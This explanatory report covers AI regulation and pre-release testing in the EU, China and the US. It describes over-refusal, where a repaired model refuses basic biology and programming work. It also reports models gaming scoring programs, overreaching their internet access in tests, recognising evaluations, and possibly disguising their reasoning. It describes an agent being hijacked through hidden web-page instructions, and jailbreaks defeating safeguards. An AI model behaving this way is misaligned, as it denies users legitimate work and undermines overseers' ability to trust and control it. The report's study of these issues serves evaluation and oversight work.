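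The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set fixed dates, postponing the rules for Annex III uses by 16 months and those for AI in products by 12 months. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied. The EU took just over eight months to pass this postponement, which is quick.

Fixed dates let companies plan, but they don't speed up work on the standards. If the remaining standards are late again, the EU will have to apply the rules without them or postpone a second time.

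The omnibus also clarified which older systems are exempt. If a provider has put at least one unit of a system on the market before the rules start, it can keep selling that system without an assessment until it significantly changes the design. A company could therefore rush out a hiring tool in November 2027 and then avoid improving it. It is hard to predict how many will do this, since customers may not want a tool that falls behind its competitors. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

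Some of the changes strengthen the Act. Jacobs and colleagues had complained that many product assessments did not include an audit of the company's quality management, including how the company monitors a product after sale. The omnibus now requires a quality management assessment for AI in these products, which seems to close most of that gap.

It also bans AI systems that create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, just over four months after publication. A ban needs no notified bodies or harmonised standard, so it can start much sooner than a certification scheme.

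### How general-purpose models got into the Act

The 2021 proposal classified AI systems by their intended purpose, but the same general-purpose model can write poems or screen job applicants. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months after the proposal and six days before the member states' governments agreed on their negotiating position. Parliament and the Council then had to fit general-purpose models into a law designed for narrower systems. They settled the text in December 2023, after three days of talks.

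Their solution was a separate set of duties. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations are presumed to pose "systemic risk". Their developers must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

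These duties do not include getting a certificate. A frontier model does not need assessment by a notified body and gets no CE mark. Its developer can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, but the code does not give a presumption of conformity. If someone builds a high-risk system on the model, only that system needs a conformity assessment.

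Lawmakers added the duties for general-purpose models last, but these duties began on 2 August 2025, 28 months before the first high-risk rules are due. One reason is that they did not depend on harmonised standards or a new group of assessors.

The EU AI Act's obligations for general-purpose AI models took effect a year before the Commission could enforce them. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff in late July, according to Stan's earlier *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The most likely bottleneck for frontier models in the EU is therefore the assessment itself.

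### China's filing system

China regulated generative AI much faster than the EU. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, published draft rules on 11 April 2023, 132 days after ChatGPT's release. The final rules took effect on 15 August, eight and a half months after the release. The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect 32 months after the release.

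The CAC could move so quickly partly because it needed no new statute or procedure. It already required security assessments from online services that could influence public opinion, and since 2022 it had made companies file details of their recommendation algorithms. The 2023 rules applied both requirements to generative AI services for the public in mainland China. They do not cover models that a company uses only internally.

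A provider first assesses its own service and sends the results to the provincial office of the CAC. Officials there review the documents and can test the model before passing the case to the national office. The provider can launch once the filing is complete. An app that only uses a model that already has a filing goes through a simpler local registration.

In February 2024 a national standards committee published detailed tests, which later became the basis of a national standard. Providers need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including political content, discrimination and commercial secrets. In a sample of 1,000 answers, at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and may refuse no more than 5% of those it should answer.

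The first large group of chatbots, including Baidu's Ernie Bot, opened to the public on 31 August 2023. Baidu had presented Ernie Bot five and a half months earlier, in March, but much of that time was spent waiting for the rules. The CAC reported that 302 services had completed the filing by the end of 2024, 238 of them during that year, or about 20 a month. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that the whole process took months, and that one company had failed its first attempt and had not been clearly told why.

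China's system shows that a government can review AI services before release and approve a steady flow of them. It is weaker evidence that a government could do the same when testing for the dangers that worry frontier developers. The Chinese tests mainly check what a chatbot says, and the state has defined which answers are unacceptable. Testing whether an agent could break into a power company's network is much harder. The Chinese tests also serve political censorship, which governments elsewhere would not want to copy.

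### Anthropic's aviation model

Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would make testing compulsory for frontier models in the United States. Amodei compares this to certification by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. Any model above a threshold of computing power would need outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over the AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

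The threshold lets the government arrange testing early, because developers know before a training run starts roughly how much computing power it will use. The threshold is a less reliable guide to danger. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so a threshold that catches every dangerous model this year may miss some next year.

The government could block a model only because of those four risks, and the law would include protections against political favouritism. Either a public agency or private organisations under government inspection could do the testing. The proposal also calls for strong security around model weights and prompt reporting of safety incidents.

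A US scheme could draw on people at CAISI who already know how to test unreleased models, but the government still lacks the necessary law and agreed pass marks. The FAA can compare a new aircraft with detailed safety requirements that grew out of decades of flights and accidents, but nobody has comparable requirements for a model's ability to help with a biological attack. NIST's draft guide to measuring uplift would help with only part of one of the four risks.

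Amodei says the aviation model suits the current stage of AI, but he thinks the most powerful systems may "perhaps relatively soon" resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft and need stricter controls. If Congress took as long over this law as it has over earlier AI bills, the scheme could already be out of date by Amodei's own standards when it started.

### Certificates for an organisation's procedures

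Companies can already get an AI certificate without waiting for legislation. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies and procedures an organisation follows to develop or use AI responsibly. The organisation must assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, keep records, audit itself and correct problems.

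A certification body usually reviews the documents first and then checks whether staff follow them. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had such a certificate.

The certificate covers a developer's procedures, not the safety of its models. An auditor can confirm that the developer tests its models for dangerous biological knowledge and that a manager signs off on the results, without repeating the tests or deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A company with excellent records could therefore still release a dangerous model. The accreditation rules reflect this difference by applying one standard to bodies that certify management systems and another to bodies that certify products.

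Procedures change more slowly than models, so a three-year certificate makes more sense for a management system than it would for Claude. Anthropic has released several generations of Claude since January 2025, and an auditor could reasonably find that the same risk process covered all of them. The certificate gives a hospital useful background for choosing a supplier, but little evidence about whether the newest model is suitable for patients.

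ISO/IEC 42001 could not simply replace EN 18286, because it leaves an organisation largely free to set its own objectives, whereas the AI Act sets legal requirements to protect other people. But both standards deal with how a company should be run, which is easier to agree on than how safe a particular AI system must be.

### Where the time goes

| Design | Law | Standard | Assessors | Assessment |
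|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | 39 months from proposal to entry into force | First of five main standards came 38 months after the request | Approval of medical-device bodies may start in early 2027 | Compulsory from December 2027 at the earliest |
| EU, general-purpose models | Same law | Code of practice came 11 months after the law | Evaluation unit of 36 people | Possible since August 2026 |
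| China, public AI services | Rules took effect 8.5 months after ChatGPT | Detailed tests came 6 months later | Existing government offices | Can take months |
| Anthropic's proposal | Not passed | No agreed pass marks | CAISI or private testers | Not yet known |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | None needed | Published in December 2023 | Commercial certification bodies | Full audit every three years, with yearly checks |

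In the EU, technical bodies working by consensus have been about as slow as legislators. The EU took 39 months to turn its proposal into law, and it will have taken another 40 to start applying the first high-risk rules.

China avoided most of that delay by giving the work to an agency that already had the necessary powers and staff. Copying this would mean accepting a regulator with wide discretion, which the EU's slower procedures are partly meant to prevent.

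### Narrow products and frontier models

Certification suits a hiring tool better than a frontier model. A hiring tool does one task, so an assessor can run old applications through it and measure whether it ranks equally qualified men and women differently. Its maker may also leave it unchanged long enough for the result to stay useful. A frontier model can do thousands of tasks, and its developer may replace it within three months.

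The distinction is blurred because many narrow tools now run on general-purpose models. A hiring tool built on such a model may behave differently after the model's developer updates it, even if the tool's maker has changed nothing. The AI Act requires the model's supplier to agree in writing with the maker of a high-risk system on what information and technical access it will provide. That should help the maker notice updates, but it does not prevent them.

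Defenders of certification can reply that a standard can set a goal and let the developer choose how to meet it and prove that it has been met. The goal might be, for example, that a model must not give a novice substantial help with making a biological weapon. Such a standard could outlast many models. EU product law has worked in a similar way since the 1980s. The statute sets the essential requirements, and voluntary standards offer one way to meet them.

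The AI Act has tested that reply, and the result so far is discouraging. Its requirements were already written as goals, which providers could have met by any suitable method from August 2026. The EU still postponed the requirements, partly because the standards were not ready and complying without those standards would have cost too much. Companies wanted to know what would count as proof. When a standard leaves the method open, the assessor has to judge whether an unfamiliar safety argument is good enough. That takes more expertise than working through a checklist, and Europe is short of skilled assessors.

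The reply is stronger if the scheme covers only a few severe risks, as Anthropic's would. A frontier model has many uses, but someone testing whether it helps novices make biological weapons has one question to answer, much like the assessor of a hiring tool. They would have to answer it again for every major model, often within weeks. A permanent team with early access might manage that, but the EU's system of notified bodies, which has yet to carry out its first compulsory assessment under the AI Act, probably could not.

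## Outside testing of a model before release

While the EU is still arranging to approve its assessors, CAISI in Washington and AISI in London already have permanent staff and early access to some frontier models. But they can test an unreleased model only if its developer gives them access. In 2026 the White House also began to influence who sees a model and when.

### One review from start to finish

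METR's review of OpenAI's GPT-5, from the summer of 2025, is old by the standards of this field, but METR published an unusually full account of it.

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, as OpenAI's private testers generally do. It disclosed in its report that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text before publication. CAISI's agreements with developers focus on cyberattacks, biological risks and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

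METR had GPT-5 for about four weeks before its release on 7 August. How much testers can learn in that time depends on the kind of access they have. With ordinary access, they send the model prompts much as a customer would. They can measure how well the model writes software this way, but it will refuse many questions about pathogens or break-ins, and they can't tell from a refusal what it knows. People who test for dangerous abilities therefore want a version with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testing that version also better shows what a thief could do with stolen weights, because a thief can remove the safeguards.

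Testers may also ask for internal information, such as how the developer trained the model. OpenAI let METR read the model's full reasoning for some of the tests and answered a list of questions about training. One concern was whether training had taught the model to disguise its reasoning, in which case METR could have learned little by reading it for signs of sabotage. METR had to take OpenAI's answers largely on trust.

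Four weeks is too short to invent and check a good test of a new danger, so reviewers mostly use tests they already have. METR was worried that GPT-5 could speed up AI research more than tenfold, acquire money and computers and keep itself running against people's wishes, or mislead researchers and sabotage their work. It ran GPT-5 on its collection of timed software tasks instead of trying to stage any of these dangers, and argued that a model would need to complete much longer tasks before it could do such things.

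Testers also have to draw out the model's full ability, which they call elicitation, because poor elicitation makes a dangerous model look harmless. They give the model tools and plenty of computing time, and let it run commands and correct its own mistakes. They read failed attempts to check whether the test was at fault. They also read successful ones, because models sometimes get a high score by exploiting the scoring program. METR counted those attempts as failures.

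METR estimated GPT-5's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from about one hour to four and a half. It concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe in any of the three ways it considered. The interval is wide, but even its upper end was far below the level that worried METR. A model much closer to that level would need a far more precise measurement, and probably more than four weeks of testing.

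When testers find a fault, they normally report it privately to the developer first, with the steps needed to reproduce it. The developer changes the model or its safeguards, and the testers try again if there is time, which there often isn't, as AISI found with GPT-5.5. The results may then appear in the developer's system card or in a report by the testers, or they may go unpublished.

### Faults that testers found and developers fixed

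The best-documented success is CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product from July 2025 that operates a computer on the user's behalf. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in it. OpenAI's engineers would at first have considered the flaws useless to an attacker because of the product's other defences. CAISI got past those defences by combining the flaws with a hijacking attack, in which hidden text on a web page gives an agent new instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time and let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

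Early access to the agent helped CAISI learn how the system worked, but CAISI found the flaws only after the flawed version was on sale.

AISI's work on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, which began in May 2025, lasted longer and covered both ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of the safeguards and versions of the models that refused nothing, and switched off individual defences so that AISI could test the others separately. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports, and in response to some of them OpenAI changed its software, its policy enforcement or the training of its automatic filters. Anthropic described similar work the same month. It restructured part of its safeguards after the two institutes found a way to defeat them.

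These cases show that outsiders can find faults a well-funded developer has missed. They don't show how often this happens, because the developers chose which cases to describe. The faults were also ones that a developer would want to fix anyway and could fix easily. A one-day software repair doesn't show whether a company would delay a profitable model for three months at a government tester's request.

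### The US order of June 2026

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 gave other parts of the US government a role in testing. Its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out a sequence for models with advanced hacking abilities:

1. Officials develop classified benchmarks of what AI models can do in cybersecurity.
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials.
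3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who use the model early to protect critical infrastructure.
5. The developer releases the model to the public when it chooses.

The 30 days therefore come before the release to partners, and the public may wait longer. The order sets no time limit for the NSA's decision in the second step. A developer that wanted to avoid delay would have to ask well before finishing its model.

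The benchmarks cover only cybersecurity, so a model could help a novice make a biological weapon and still fall outside the order, although CAISI might test it for that under a separate agreement. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* says that the classified evaluation is in addition to such agreements, and that the order creates no licence, compulsory testing or government veto.

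Trump had planned to sign a version of the order on 21 May but postponed it, saying it could hinder the US lead over China. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* says the administration had reportedly considered compulsory reviews and dropped the idea. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) reports that the May draft would have given the government up to 90 days. Some people in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. BGR also notes that the signed order added the Commerce Secretary, whose department includes CAISI, to the officials who must be consulted.

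| Testing period | Calendar days |
|---|---|
| Apollo's test of GPT-6 Astra | 3 |
| Limit that some in the industry wanted in the US order | 14 |
| METR's test of GPT-5 | about 28 |
| 20 business days, from the EU's code of practice | about 28 |
| US order as signed | up to 30 |
| GPT-6 Astra's time as OpenAI's newest top model | 75 |
| US draft of May 2026 | up to 90 |

Thirty days is a defensible length for the review. It is about the period given as appropriate for most evaluations in the EU's code, and 14 days would have been half as long. A 90-day review of GPT-6 Astra would have lasted longer than Astra was OpenAI's top model. OpenAI might then have slowed its releases, or it might have declined to take part, which the order allows.

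### An unpublished framework

Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to turn the order into a working framework. On 3 August the White House said the framework was final, but it did not disclose the document, the measures to be used in testing or the date when companies would start using the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News.

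The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, later refused to produce key documents despite the agreement. The public can therefore read the order's instructions to agencies but not the documents the agencies wrote in response.

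Some secrecy is reasonable because a published hacking benchmark could show attackers which abilities to look for, and developers could train their models to do well on it. But the general procedure needs less protection than the test questions. Knowing how long the NSA takes to classify a model and who sees the results would help companies decide whether to take part. Outsiders would also need this information to judge whether the scheme works.

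The NSA's dual role is another problem. Its director both helps to set the threshold and decides which models meet it, and the Federation of American Scientists objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that nobody outside the agency can catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the evaluations, while the government still makes the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and defence contracts, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. The Federation admits that another assessor would take more time but considers the delay manageable. That seems right if the centres check the benchmarks once, in advance. If they had to check every result within the same 30 days, the NSA would have less time for testing.

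It is also unclear how voluntary the scheme is. Arnold & Porter notes that the order mentions no consequences for a company that stays out, which leaves agencies free to create incentives. Davis Wright Tremaine warns that officials could use early access to extract concessions, and that a classified threshold lets them widen the scheme without telling the public.

The Trump administration may have begun controlling access to new models before it finished its framework for reviewing them. In mid-July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves, and that it had asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies'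 releases. Both accounts can be true, because a company that depends on the government for contracts and export permission may treat a request as an instruction. By the end of July, it was still uncertain whether the framework would be truly voluntary, according to *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026).

Others think the order is too weak. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, welcomed it but told Roll Call that he would go further. He and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have a bill that would make the Energy Department run compulsory reviews of advanced AI. Two advocacy groups, the Alliance for Secure AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, also called on Congress to make the reviews compulsory. A published law would at least settle what companies must do. Under the present arrangement, they may face pressure that has no clear limits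 and that no court has examined.

### CAISI's capacity and independence

The Biden administration founded CAISI as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration has renamed it twice, first in June 2025. The latest name fits Trump's order that the executive branch replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", which Open Magazine reported in *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*.

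The US center for AI safety had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, which is a lot for a small body. Congress first appropriated money for it in 2024, up to $10 million. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News, calls the center "tiny" and reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

However, CAISI still issues guidance. NIST's recent news lists CAISI's draft on measuring uplift and a document on preparing for incidents during training and testing. Such guidance explains to others how to test, but the loss of research findings is more serious. Without them, a hospital or a foreign government cannot learn what CAISI found in a particular model, and other scientists cannot point out mistakes in its methods.

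CAISI has also moved closer to the White House. Staff were recently asked to report informally to an office there, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), although the centre is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that in October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had invited both men to help manage CAISI.

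One practical argument for this is that officials who decide AI policy would get test results sooner, and Reuters mentions problems with coordination. But a testing body is useful partly because people believe its results, including the inconvenient ones. If its staff answer to officials who also want American companies to beat China, outsiders will find it harder to tell whether a review that raises no concerns means the model is safe. Losing three senior people would also weaken a body this small.

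### Which government tests first

AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep the new models from AISI until American testers had examined them.

The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reports that a senior official told Politico that the developers were American companies and that this had been US policy for every new frontier model. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI. The White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

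The administration had reversed the request by 11 October, according to a *Telegraph* report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Developers may again share models with AISI before release, but they don't have to. The change came too late for a British review to influence the September launches, because those models had already been public for almost three weeks.

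Security officials had an understandable reason for going first. If a model can find unknown flaws in government networks, each additional copy is another chance for a leak. But the policy left Britain less time to protect its own networks and removed a second group of testers who might have noticed something the Americans missed.

Review also takes longer when governments test a model one after the other. If American testers used their full 30 days and AISI then took 20 business days, the review would take about 58 days. If both worked at once, it would take 30. Developers under commercial pressure are unlikely to accept the longer review, so a rule that one government must finish first will often mean that the other does not test the model before release.

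### What the EU's code expects

The EU's code of practice makes the developer responsible for finding outside testers. A company that signs the code's safety and security chapter commits to having qualified, independent evaluators examine any model with systemic risk, in addition to its own testing. The company is exempt if the model is similar to an earlier one already shown to be safe and is no more capable on the relevant benchmarks. It is also exempt if it looked for evaluators early enough, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

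The code also calls for evaluators to have enough time, computing power and access to the model, which can include its reasoning and a version with few safeguards. Without these details, a company could satisfy the requirement by giving an inexperienced firm three days of access to a chatbot.

The first exception is sensible for minor updates and will rarely apply to a new flagship model, which usually scores higher than the last. The second could become a loophole because good evaluators are scarce and get booked up. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. But a company that doesn't sign must still meet the AI Act's duties and can expect the Commission to ask how it does so.

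The code is public, unlike the framework that US agencies wrote under the June order. It covers biological risks and loss of control as well as hacking, and the Commission can now use its enforcement powers if a developer's testing falls short of the law. But the code does not give the outside evaluators a veto, and the developer usually chooses and pays them.

### What tests can miss

The most obvious weakness of outside testing is how short it is. Apollo had three days with Astra and gathered too little evidence to support a conclusion either way. More time and earlier access would each help, which is one reason some evaluators now work inside companies.

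More testing time does not help if the test measures the wrong thing. In 2025 METR gave 18 real tasks from open-source software projects to an agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of the passing code was ready to use when people reviewed it. Some of it lacked documentation or had quality problems that the tests did not check. Newer models are far better, but any automatically marked test can have a gap between scores and useful work. These tests overstated the agent's ability, but a test can just as easily understate a danger, for example if it consists of biology questions when the real risk is that the model can guide someone through laboratory work.

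Small changes to a test can also produce very different results. In AISI's hacking exercises, clearer instructions about internet access almost eliminated Astra's overreach. Customers' instructions vary far more than AISI's did, so neither version of the test shows how often Astra will misbehave for them. Many recent models can recognise that they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

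Sudden gains are harder to deal with because testers choose tasks according to what they expect a model to be able to do. If it completes nearly all of them, testers know that its ability exceeds what the tasks can measure, but not by how much. METR's time-horizon estimates for new models nearly doubled between December 2025 and February 2026, so a set of tasks that was hard enough at the start of that period could have been too easy by the end. Users may also find better ways to run a model after release, and tests done earlier with simple tools cannot measure what it will do with better ones.

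METR could tolerate a large error in its testing of GPT-5 because the model was far from the level that would have caused concern. As models get closer to dangerous levels, this safety margin shrinks and the same error could change the conclusion. Outside testing is therefore likely to get less reliable just as more people want to rely on it, unless the tests improve as quickly as the models. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) similarly argues that frontier AI is exposing the limits of today's testing systems.

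A review that finds a danger is usually more informative than one that doesn't. If CAISI takes control of a user's computer through an agent, the agent has a flaw, but a failed attempt may mean that the agent is secure or that CAISI needed another week. Developers and politicians who call a model safe because it "passed" an outside review ignore this difference.

### The costs of waiting

A review can delay a model that would prevent harm. Cybersecurity is the clearest case, because defenders and attackers need much the same ability. A model that finds an unknown flaw in a hospital's software can help the hospital repair it or help a criminal break in. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Anthropic has given its Claude Mythos model only to a small group of companies, which reportedly used it to find thousands of flaws in widely used software. A review that delayed their access would have left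 those flaws open for longer.

Arnold & Porter warns that other AI systems will develop the same abilities, some without restrictions. Defenders with the best American models therefore have a temporary lead over attackers, who will not wait for a review. If that lead is six months, a 30-day review uses up a sixth of it, and the 90 days in the May draft would have used half.

This argument is strongest against keeping a model from everyone and weaker against staged release, where trusted defenders get the model before the public and can repair flaws before most attackers have the same tool. The June order follows this approach, although the government may take up to 30 days before the defenders get access. The order also told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to these models. Those organisations have few security staff and probably need the help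 more than a large bank does.

How well this works depends on who counts as a trusted partner. The Federation of American Scientists complains that the order sets no criteria for this and wants NIST to publish some. Without them, a small hospital cannot tell whether it qualifies, and officials could favour companies with good political connections. The order also created a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. It was due by 2 July and opened about two weeks late. That is fast for a government, but the delay was still half as long as the whole review period.

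Finding flaws faster helps only if somebody repairs them. A hospital that takes three months to install a software update gains little from getting a model 30 days sooner, and publishing a flaw early could harm it. For such organisations, a slower release with help installing repairs may be safer than a quick release without it.

A developer that volunteers for review can also lose customers to a rival that did not, if the review delays its release by a month. Foreign companies are outside the scheme altogether. Even a careful company therefore has a reason to stay out. Compulsory testing for every large developer would remove the disadvantage among American companies, but it would not affect Chinese companies, which Trump compared with American ones in May.

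Testers could avoid much of the delay by starting on an earlier checkpoint while the developer finishes the model. They could build their tests, learn how the model behaves and report serious problems before the release date is fixed. The final version may behave differently, so testers would still need a few days to test it at the end, when the company is most impatient to launch.

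## Blocking, delaying or withdrawing a model

When AISI found a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards, it could tell OpenAI, but it could not change the model or keep it off the market. A finding protects people only if someone with power over the model acts on it, whether that is the developer, a government or a court.

The developer can act fastest. A closed model runs on servers its developer owns or rents, so the developer can switch it off, restrict it to certain customers or stop training without asking anyone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. But the developer loses the most money by stopping, and it may not agree there is a problem.

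A government needs legal authority to block, delay or withdraw a model. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to restrict a general-purpose model's access to the EU market. The United States has no statute written for this purpose. A commenter on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, points out that no US statute explicitly mentions frontier training runs or limits on capability. The commenter expects that officials would have to rely on emergency economic powers or the Defense Production Act, neither of which anyone has used to slow a technology down. The Supreme Court has also read the emergency powers narrowly, ruling 6–3 that they do not authorise peacetime tariffs.

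A court can order a company to stop, sometimes within days. But someone has to bring a case first, and a judge has to understand a technical dispute well enough to decide it.

In June 2026 the Trump administration found another legal route, export control, and used it to take a frontier model away from its customers.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to customers worldwide on 9 June. Fable has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and is available only to selected organisations, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

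According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable's safeguards before its release. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safeguards across a wide range of requests. Anthropic had warned at launch that someone would probably find one eventually, and that narrower jailbreaks were possible for every model in the industry.

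Researchers at Amazon found a way to get information from Fable about carrying out a cyberattack, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Their discovery led to the government's order. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration feared hostile actors could get past the safeguards in the same way. Bove also cites a *Politico* report that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that Amodei resisted.

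The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, three days after the release. It required the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone the same day, without trying to sort its users by nationality, and left its other models running.

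Anthropic complied with the order but objected to it. The letter had given no details of the security concern, and officials had described their evidence only verbally. Anthropic said that the demonstration it reviewed had revealed a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, nobody could release a new frontier model.

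On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited group, which Bove puts at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic added new safeguards, and customers began to regain access to Fable on 1 July.

### Judging the Fable order

The government needed three days to order the withdrawal and a few hours to get it, far less time than any of the outside reviews described so far. Lifting the order took another 18 days, probably in part because nobody had written down in advance what Anthropic would have to fix, so the two sides had to negotiate it.

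Even three days is a long time if a weakness is serious. Attackers could have used Fable from the moment of its release, and they could keep whatever they had learned by 12 June. The power to withdraw a model limits the damage from a weakness that reviewers missed, but it cannot replace a review before release.

It is harder to say whether the order was technically sound. Anthropic's best argument is that if GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, an attacker who lost access to Fable could have switched to it, and the withdrawal protected nobody. But this account comes from the company that was losing business. The government may also have worried less about those particular flaws than about what else the same method could get from a stronger model. Someone independent would have had to compare the models on the same tasks to settle the question, and the government did not wait for that before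 issuing the order.

With the repair, Fable now blocks some cybersecurity requests or passes them to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Within days, users complained that Fable was refusing basic biology questions and restricting their programming work, and Anthropic promised to get better at telling misuse from legitimate requests. Some mistaken refusals are probably unavoidable, since defenders and attackers ask a model for similar things.

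Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. Export controls were an awkward legal basis for a recall because they concern what foreigners may receive. The order worked as a recall only because Anthropic could not easily separate its foreign users from its American ones. A developer that verified its users' nationality might have kept the model running in the United States. Customers who had built Fable into their own products had to find every tool that depended on it and choose a replacement with no notice.

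*Fable's Return and Fallout* questions whether governments should intervene in releases at all, since they could end up letting only a few favoured models through. If governments do intervene, it argues that companies need a predictable process and must know what standard to meet. It also expects other countries to respond by building their own frontier models or finding less restrictive suppliers, since Washington can evidently cut off their access in an evening. The article discloses that Andrew Ng, DeepLearning.AI's founder, sits on Amazon's board.

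Anthropic does not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wants a process set out in statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." The settlement was a small step towards such a process. Anthropic agreed to give federal testers its frontier models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The two sides had no such scale in June and were arguing about different questions.

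### A request and three voluntary stops

While Fable was still offline, the administration took a gentler approach with OpenAI. On 24 June, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government had asked the company to release GPT-5.6 first to a short list of trusted partners. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials would be "approving access customer by customer" during this preview. The request came out of talks with the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office. OpenAI released the model more widely in July.

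For customers this was much better than the Fable order, because nobody lost a tool they already relied on. It also put the delay before the release, when it can still prevent misuse. But a request has no stated legal basis or criteria, and a company that agrees to one has nothing to challenge in court. OpenAI was free to refuse in principle, but it was watching its main competitor lose its best model under an order that followed a refusal.

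Developers have also paused work on their own initiative. OpenAI did so for two weeks in August, which delayed some of Astra's training. It paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, this time halting training and evaluation of its most capable models. It now runs frontier training without a live internet connection. No outsider could have responded as precisely, because only OpenAI knew what had happened and which jobs to stop.

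Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no incident prompted the decision. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. The company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied in January.

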